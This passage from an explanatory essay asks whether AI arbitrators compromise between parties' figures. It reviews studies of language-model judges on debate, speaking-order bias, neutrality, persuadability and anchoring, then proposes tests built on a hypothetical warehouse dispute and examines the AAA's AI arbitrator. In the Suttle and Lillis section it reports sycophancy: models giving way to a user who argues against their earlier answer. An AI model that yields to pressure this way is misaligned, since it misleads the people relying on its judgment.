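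Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of differing skill, which showed whether judges followed the better advocate. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with skill. When two copies of a more persuasive model debated each other, the judge was right more often. This is reassuring for disputes in which both sides have equally good agents, but less so when a builder can afford a much better agent than the owner, since skill also helped debaters defending the wrong answer.

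The judges in these debates included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, which their makers replaced long ago. They strongly favored the debater in one position in the transcript, so the researchers had them judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

Judges do not seem to do better on facts that people argue about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 70.1% for human judges.

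The researchers then gave the GPT-4o judge a persona, a short description of one of the human participants that included age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Adding the persona changed the results far more than replacing GPT-4o with a small model did. The findings about GPT-4o as a judge are therefore specific to the instructions it was given, and the same will be true of any AI chair. The experiment couldn't show whether judges follow the better advocate, because the same model argued both sides.

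The clearest evidence on speaking order comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Its judges included three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model gave one verdict before the debate and another after it. The transcript had two versions, one with the correct argument first and one with it second. The table gives the models' accuracy under one of the study's prompts.

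| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

When the two arguments appear in each order equally often, Gemma sides with the one it reads first about 83% of the time. Its accuracy averages 62%, compared with 77% without a debate. Qwen and Llama also do worse on average with a debate than without one.

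The bias changes direction, so it has no simple correction. The debaters in this study wrote their arguments simultaneously, and the paper contrasts its result with earlier work in which debaters spoke in turn and judges favoured the second speaker.

Order also matters when models discuss a question among themselves. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weak ones debated in turn, and the group's answer was decided by majority. The strong model had much more influence when it spoke first, and the group was less accurate when the strong model spoke last. This setup resembles arbitrators deliberating more than a chair hearing advocates. Kaplan and Mills advise a human chair to hear the other two arbitrators before giving a view, but on a panel of language models, following this advice might reduce the chair's influence.

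A longer exchange may weaken the effect of speaking first. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) put a neutral agent in discussion with a Republican and a Democrat, and tried all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three agents took more right-leaning positions when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. This difference had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. None of the agents had to reach a decision, so the result may not hold for a judge.

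### Questions without an agreed answer

If training in even-handedness makes models compromise, the effect should be strongest on questions that divide people. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 such questions, on topics ranging from moral dilemmas and immigration policy to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Unlike most studies of AI judges, it let the judge declare a tie.

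Each of five models answered the questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar reply among the options. It also compared two short answers that took opposite sides and judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral, as a simple average across the study's ten sets of questions.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two short answers | Judging a debate |
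|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 38% |

All five models were less neutral as judges than when they answered directly. On controversial policy questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku called the matter debatable 90% of the time when asked directly, but as a judge it declared a tie in only 11% of debates. This is the best available evidence that a model's political caution would not carry over to an AI chair.

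Every model declared more ties after a full debate than after comparing two short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of ties rose from almost none to well over half. Perhaps two sides become harder to choose between as each answers the other's points.

In another version, the judge scored each answer separately out of 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. By the same simple average, the models gave ties between 29% and 61% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the models often gave equal scores when both positions were well argued, whatever the positions were. An AI chair that scored the quality of the submissions instead of weighing the evidence could split the difference whenever both sides had competent agents.

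How often a model stays neutral also depends on whether its instructions mention that option. On questions for which the web offers conflicting evidence, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the instructions explicitly allowed it and 31% when they didn't. An AI chair that has to name an amount can choose a middle figure without being told it may, because it can already pick any amount between 2 million and 10 million.

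A tie differs from a compromise award. "Debatable" is a sensible answer to whether parallel universes exist, but a tribunal has to decide whether a builder broke the contract. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. A model that never declares a tie on liability might still choose a middle figure for damages, so low tie rates are only weak evidence of how it would set the amount.

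The study controlled for order by having debates judged with the two sides in both orders. Neither side had a better advocate, so the study couldn't detect a preference for one. A judge's tie rate stayed much the same whichever model supplied the debaters, which suggests that the tendency to call a tie comes from the judge rather than the debate.

Verdicts on contested questions can also be unstable. Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges decide each of their policy debates. Verdicts differed between models, and the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the motions. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the opposing cases were still easier to argue or the judges favoured a side because of where it appeared in the transcript.

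### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real tribunal. It used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with more or less time to reason, then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner.

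Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, an advocate that kept winning must have owed its success to the arguments and not to the cases. They measure a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 73 trials out of 100 and the other 27, the result is 46 ÷ 200, or 0.23. A score of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won.

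The table covers six of the twenty set-ups. The first column of figures gives the highest score for any pair of advocates, expressed as a win rate. The next shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The last shows how often the model gave its more common answer when it decided a case repeatedly with no arguments.

| Judge | Better advocate won | Verdict changed with the order | Same answer without arguments |
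|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

All twenty set-ups favored the better advocate to some extent. With DeepSeek presiding, a party with the weakest agent would lose nine times out of ten to a party with the strongest, on a question that had divided a court of appeal.

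Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters too, but their figures support this better for some models than for others. A model that gives its usual answer in 92% of runs will give different answers in up to 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), even if nothing changes between them. Gemini's verdict changed in only 11% of trials, so the order may have had no effect on it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives about 6%, but its verdict changed in 18% of trials, so the order probably did matter. These estimates assume that a model is as consistent with arguments as without them.

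A model whose verdict changes with the order of the parties doesn't always favour the same position. Mistral Small chose the party it read about second in 65% of trials. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict with the order in more than half of the trials, yet it chose the first party almost exactly half the time, because its order-dependent verdicts sometimes favoured the first party and sometimes the second.

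A low score for following the better advocate can reflect poor judgment rather than independence. GPT-5 nano had the lowest score in the table, probably because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better. When the researchers gave it only one side's argument, against the answer it had reached by itself, it changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1.

The one-sided trials also bear on whether a model would try to please both parties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when it only read an argument for the opposite result, but in 55% when the conversation included its own earlier answer and a user then argued against that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy and think that a second advocate largely removes the problem, because the model no longer has a single user to agree with. This is plausible when the model must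 name a winner, but a model that can choose any figure can give way to both users at once, and their experiment couldn't show whether it would.

A judge can be right to follow the better advocate, who may have noticed a point the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis set two copies of the same model against each other and showed one of them a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so the judges were responding at least partly to legal content.

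The model judges also responded to things that lawyers might not value. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and agreed about which was better in only 100 of 180 cases. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer. A party that knew which model would preside could instruct its agent to make more or fewer points.

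Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. They are still much closer to current systems than the judges in the debates about stories and COVID-19. Speaking order changed the verdicts of the large commercial models less often than those of most of the small ones, and *Utility Engineering* likewise found that order effects become rarer as models grow. The newest models may therefore be less sensitive to speaking order. It is unknown whether compromise follows a similar trend, because a judge that must name a winner cannot compromise.

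### From a verdict to an amount

A limited search found no experiments in which a language model sets a sum of money in a dispute between two advocate agents, and none on anchoring in damages or on whether models prefer middle options. The nearest match was *DRAssist* (2025), which asks models to help resolve disputes, such as one between an insurance company and a driver. The model receives the agreed facts, the points in dispute, both sides' arguments, the relevant law and each side's demands. An AI chair would need much the same information. The models tested were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, all small and now old.

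Research on anchoring gives some idea of how a model might decide. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, although Llama's estimates sometimes fell. These models are too weak to serve as arbitrators, but newer models can be affected too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that score other systems' work. Seven gave lower scores when they also saw the record of an earlier scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by about 0.7 of a point. The earlier score may not have been the only cause, because the record also presented the task as a revision.

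An arbitration has two anchors, one on each side of the figure that the evidence supports. Suppose an AI chair would value the warehouse claim at 9 million from the evidence alone, and each party's figure pulls that estimate a tenth of the way toward itself. The owner's 10 million adds 0.1 million and the builder's 2 million takes off 0.7 million, so the award is 8.4 million. This is exactly what the formula for the midpoint weight gives when *w* is 0.2. In general, if each figure has a pull of *a*, then

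award = (1 − 2*a*) × merits figure + *a* × claim + *a* × concession

and the last two terms together equal 2*a* times the midpoint. A chair that is anchored equally by both parties is therefore splitting the difference part of the way, without any wish to please them.

The same calculation can include speaking order. If the figure that the chair reads first pulls by two tenths and the other by one tenth, the award is 8.5 million when the owner goes first and 7.7 million when the builder does. Experiments with AI judges usually guard against this effect by swapping the order. Hearing this case both ways and averaging the results would treat the parties equally, but the average of 8.1 million would still be 0.9 million less than the evidence supports, because swapping the order doesn't remove the pull toward the middle.

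Nobody knows whether two opposing anchors combine like this in a language model. A model might give less weight to figures that are far apart, as the arbitrators in Farber and Bazerman's pay experiment did, or adopt one side's figure outright, as many of the arbitrators in Miami did. It might also tend towards a particular number whatever the two sides propose. According to the research that Prasad and Nguyen review, training on human approval makes models give more ratings of 7 out of 10. A model with a similar tendency, acting as chair, might award 70% of any claim, which would be 7 million here. That is near the midpoint of 6 million, but if the builder conceded 6 million instead of 2 million, the midpoint would rise to 8 million and the award would stay at 7 million.

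The effect of an anchor probably also depends on the kind of loss. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confident models can resist anchors even when wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when right. An AI chair might then be swayed more by anchors for lost rent than for invoiced repairs, as human arbitrators may be too.

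The role a model adopts could matter as much as the numbers. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) includes a sample case in which 34 sheep died and the parties blamed poor supervision and badly stored corn. The AI mediator proposed that the person minding the sheep bear 50% of the responsibility, the corn's owner 30% and the sheep's owner 20%. Its stated reasons for the split were each party's fault and ability to pay. The sheep's owner offered to accept 10%.

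That is ordinary mediation, and the parties were free to refuse. An arbitrator who had to apply the law couldn't normally reduce what a party owed because that party was short of money. But a model that has learned to propose such splits might also propose them when acting as chair, if it were instructed only to find a fair and balanced outcome.

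## How could one test whether an AI chair follows the merits?

A researcher can test an AI chair by changing the claimant's demand while keeping the evidence the same. If the award rises with the demand, the chair isn't following the evidence alone. Bloom tested human arbitrators in much the same way with police pay, and anyone with access to a language model can run a small version of this test.

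Suppose the file in the warehouse case contains paid invoices for 5 million in repairs, and leases and bank records that prove 3 million in lost rent. The merits figure is 8 million. The builder's advocate agent concedes 2 million in every version. The owner's agent always claims 5 million for repairs, but its claim for lost rent is 5, 9 or 15 million, which brings the total to 10, 14 or 20 million. Nothing in the file supports more than 3 million in rent. The table shows what five imaginary chairs would award, in millions.

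| How the chair decides | Owner asks for 10 | Owner asks for 14 | Owner asks for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the merits | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Follows the midpoint | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Weighs merits and midpoint equally | 7 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Awards half the claim | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Awards 7 million in every case of this kind | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A researcher who runs only the claim for 14 million cannot tell whether the chair splits the difference, because the midpoint between 14 and 2 is 8, which is also the merits figure. A chair would award 8 million whether it followed the merits, averaged the parties' figures, or combined the two approaches. The case is still worth running with the other two, because an award other than 8 million would mean that the chair has some different habit, such as halving the claim.

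When the claim goes from 10 to 20 million, the midpoint rises by 5 million, from 6 to 11. The midpoint weight is therefore

*w* = (award when the owner asks for 20 − award when the owner asks for 10) ÷ 5

A chair that halves the claim gets the same *w* of 1 as a chair that follows the midpoint, because the builder's figure never changes in these runs. The researcher can tell them apart by holding the claim at 14 million and having the builder concede nothing, 2 million or 6 million. The midpoint then rises from 7 to 8 to 10 million, while half the claim stays at 7 million.

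The evidence has to stay fixed, unlike in the Miami beachfront experiment, so the researcher should first change only the numbers in the owner's submission. In a second set of runs, the owner's agent can write a new submission for each demand. If the award changes only in the second set, the new arguments probably caused the change.

### Controls for order, skill and chance

Half the runs should put the owner's submission first and half the builder's, because order changed many verdicts in existing experiments on models. The researcher should also vary the advocates' skill by giving the owner a strong model and the builder a weak one, then swapping them, and should run the case with evenly matched models too. The results for each unequal pairing should be reported separately, because an average could hide the effect of skill.

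The chair should also decide the case with no advocates, from a file that doesn't mention what either party wants. If it awards 7 million in this version and in every other, it has undervalued the claim, but the parties haven't influenced it. If it awards 8 million without advocates and 7 million when the owner asks for 10, they have. Another set of runs can add one line stating what each side wants, with no arguments, to test whether the figures alone change the award.

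A chair that ignored the submissions would pass all of these checks. The difficulty, as Suttle and Lillis describe it, is that a good judge must be open to persuasion without simply agreeing with the best advocate. So in one version the owner should produce another lease that proves a further 1 million in lost rent. This raises the merits figure to 9 million, and a good chair will raise its award by 1 million as well.

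Some files should contain a claim that fails outright, for example because the owner brought it a year after the legal deadline. The builder's agent concedes nothing, and the correct award is zero whether the owner asks for 10 million or 20. An award of 3 million "in fairness" would suggest that the chair is compromising over liability. Each of these files needs a matching file in which the owner met the deadline, because otherwise a chair that dismissed nearly everything would score well.

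The researcher also has to run every version repeatedly, because a model's answers vary. Suppose awards on the same submissions typically vary by about 1 million. With one run at each demand, the estimate of *w* could easily be off by 0.55, which is too much to distinguish a chair that follows the merits from one that goes halfway to the midpoint. Twenty runs at each demand reduce the margin to about 0.12. Three demands, two speaking orders and three pairings of advocates make 18 combinations, so twenty runs of each would produce 360 awards from a single file. Those awards would still describe only that file, so a researcher would need dozens of files to say anything about construction disputes in general.

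Repeated runs matter most when liability is a close question, because the average award alone can't distinguish compromise from inconsistency. A chair that averages 4 million may be compromising by awarding that amount every time, or it may be unreliable, dismissing the claim in half the runs and awarding 8 million in the rest.

### If the experts can't agree on 8 million

Real losses seldom have one obviously correct value. A researcher could ask nine surveyors and lawyers to value the warehouse loss separately, without seeing the parties' figures, and use their valuations as the benchmark. Valuers who saw those figures might move toward the midpoint, and a chair that split the difference would then score well. Using real awards as the benchmark has a similar problem, since some may have been compromises.

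Suppose the nine valuations run from 6.5 to 9.5 million, with 8 million in the middle. An award of 7 million is within the range of reasonable opinion, so the researcher shouldn't count it as an error. But if the award goes from 7 to 9.5 million when the owner raises its demand, the chair has drifted, even though both awards are in the range. The formula for *w* uses only the change in the award, so the experts don't need to agree on the merits figure, as long as the evidence stays the same. Suttle and Lillis's persuadability score avoids the need for a right answer in a similar way.

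A disagreement over the law needs different treatment. If the experts disagree about whether the contract caps the builder's liability at 2 million, the builder owes either 2 or 8 million, and the average, 5 million, is wrong on both readings. The researcher can state the correct reading in the file, or make the clause unclear and check whether the chair picks a reading or awards a figure in between.

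A good test set would include both files on which the experts agree and files on which they disagree, and the results for each would be reported separately. The files on which they agree would mostly be claims for invoices and fixed prices. If vague evidence makes a chair rely on the parties' figures, as the pay experiments suggest, using only those files would exclude the cases where drift is most likely.

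### Procedures that might reduce drift

A researcher can use the same test to evaluate a procedure by running the files with and without it and checking whether *w* falls and whether the awards get closer to the merits figure.

One option is to have the chair decide liability before seeing any figures, so that it can't respond to doubts about liability by reducing the damages. The Miami arbitrators' near-agreement on the mining contract supports this only weakly, because the experiment didn't compare that question with a version that included damages.

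An AI chair can separate the two stages more completely than a person can. One copy of the model decides liability. A fresh copy then receives only the finding that the builder is liable and sets the amount, so it can't reduce the award because of doubts in the first copy's reasoning. The main difficulty is preparing the documents, because somebody has to remove the figures, which is awkward when the alleged breach is an unpaid invoice. A human tribunal may also need two hearings. A mistake on liability will cost one party the full amount, with no compromise to reduce the loss.

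To guard against anchoring, which affected both human arbitrators and most of the models in the scoring experiment, the chair could also estimate the loss from the documents alone before reading the parties' numbers. After reading them, it could change its estimate only by naming the evidence that justifies the change. If 8 million becomes 8.5 million because the owner points to a lease the chair had overlooked, the parties can check the lease. Farber's closed-offer procedure for pay disputes used the same idea.

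The parties' figures can contain useful information, though. A concession of 2 million normally sets a minimum, and an expert's calculation may explain a method the chair wouldn't have found. On a claim for ten years of lost profits, a chair that had seen neither side's figures might make a wild first estimate and then stick to it.

Ruling separately on each head of damage makes a compromise easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. The owner's 10 million consists of 5 million for repairs and 5 million for rent. Suppose the builder's 2 million is all for repairs. A chair that averaged each item would award 3.5 million for repairs and 2.5 million for rent, a total of 6 million, which is also the midpoint between the two sides' totals. The chair therefore has to give a reason for each amount, in line with the fuller reasoning that Weber and colleagues recommend.

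Reasons are weaker protection than they look, because Bloom's arbitrators gave reasons and still followed the offers, and a language model can plausibly justify almost any number. But the separate rulings allow one useful check. If the owner raises only its demand for rent, the award for repairs shouldn't change. This procedure takes an AI chair very little effort, although somebody has to read the longer award.

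A tribunal-appointed expert gives the chair a figure that neither party commissioned. Such an expert might have helped the Miami arbitrators choose between the two valuations of the beach, but none of the experiments on awards tested whether appointing one reduces splitting. The parties must pay the expert, wait for the report and be given a chance to challenge it. The chair might also adopt the report without checking it, so the researcher should plant an error in it, such as a set of invoices counted twice.

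A quantity surveyor (someone who measures and prices building work) who hadn't seen the parties' figures would be a more independent expert for testing an AI chair than another copy of the same model. A copy shouldn't be used because it would probably share the chair's tendencies.

The most drastic procedure is final-offer arbitration, where the chair has to adopt one side's figure whole. It rules out a middle award but works badly on these files. A chair that correctly valued the loss at 8 million would have to award 10 million if the owner asked for 10. If the owner asked for 14, that figure and the other side's 2 million would be equally far from 8, so the speaking order might decide the case. If the owner asked for 20, the chair would have to award only 2 million. Across these three requests, the awards would miss the merits figure by 2, 6 and 6 million, while simple averaging would miss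 it by 2, 0 and 3 million.

An owner who understood the rule would ask for less than 20 million, and the rule is used in pay disputes because it encourages that restraint. But in a rights arbitration, the owner is entitled to what the law and the evidence support, even if its agent asked for too much. The parties would have to agree to give up that entitlement. They would also be relying on an all-or-nothing choice, and model judges have favoured the better advocate in decisions of that kind.

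### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association already offers a system that drafts awards. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) dates its launch to November 2025 and reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. A human arbitrator signs every award.

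The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure, which both parties must accept. The claimant states the amount it wants and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. The claimant then files its arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each step has a limit of ten business days. A counterclaim adds another reply. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.

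The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries. Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, explains in its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that the system is a series of AI agents, which ask each party, "Did I get it right?" She expects parties to accept a loss more readily if they know the system understood their case. She may well be right, but an accurate summary of both positions doesn't prevent an award halfway between them.

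The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's national roster. According to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, this person edits the AI's summaries of the key issues, comments on its analysis of them, and then reviews a draft award, any part of which they can approve, edit or rewrite. The parties don't see the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell whether the final figure came from the AI or from the person who signed the award.

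According to the product page, the AI doesn't decide cases on its own, but under the rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The AI's draft could anchor the human arbitrator who reviews it. If the draft awards the warehouse owner 6 million and the evidence supports 8 million, the reviewer might raise the award to 7 million and believe the error is fixed. The final award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticizes the AAA for publishing no firm guidance on how closely the human must examine the case. The AAA could measure the risk of anchoring by having some reviewers write down their own figure before they read the draft.

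The rules include few of the procedures that might reduce drift. They don't hide the claimant's demand from the AI while it considers liability, and they require only "brief reasoning". The process considers only the parties' submissions, so there is no obvious place for an independent expert. When there is no counterclaim, the claimant has the first and last word, so any effect of speaking order would favor the same side each time.

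The training awards could also cause drift. If construction arbitrators typically allow about half of one kind of claim, a model trained on their awards could learn to award about half, whatever the evidence in a new case. The AAA's own counts suggest that few business awards fall near half the claim, but those counts cover all kinds of business dispute. A model could also learn some other usual share just as easily.

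The system's scope has remained narrow. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported in May that the AAA expected to extend the system to other kinds of case later in the year. But in a podcast summarised in Bracewell's *ICDR Ireland* (2026), a vice president of the AAA's international division still described it as a tool for domestic construction cases and said that adoption in the EU and the UK would face restrictions.

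Quinn Emanuel also reported that the AI arbitrator had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. A limited search found no later report of one. The results published by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) concern speed and cost. It claims that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, gives the same figures and attributes them to early testing, so they can't have come from disputes the system had resolved for paying parties. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives another AAA estimate, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a considerably larger time saving.

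None of these publications addresses compromise. The arbitrator Mike Pipkin, in *From Skeptic to Steward*, recalls that he and other construction lawyers spent part of 2025 checking the system's outputs, logic and ease of use. He came to trust it, but he gives no figures for the awards it drafted. The AAA keeps cases confidential, but it has published anonymous statistics on its arbitrators' awards for decades. It could do the same here by listing, for each case, the amount claimed, the amount conceded, the AI's draft figure and the final award. It could also run invented disputes through the system with demands of 10, 14 and 20 million.

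Parties may be able to learn some of this before filing. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which Quinn Emanuel describes as using the same analytical reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's submission. The warehouse owner could enter its case three times, changing only the demand. If the predicted award rose from 8 million to 9.5 million with the demand, the owner would expect an inflated claim to add 1.5 million. The owner would have no reason to exaggerate if the prediction stayed at 8 million.
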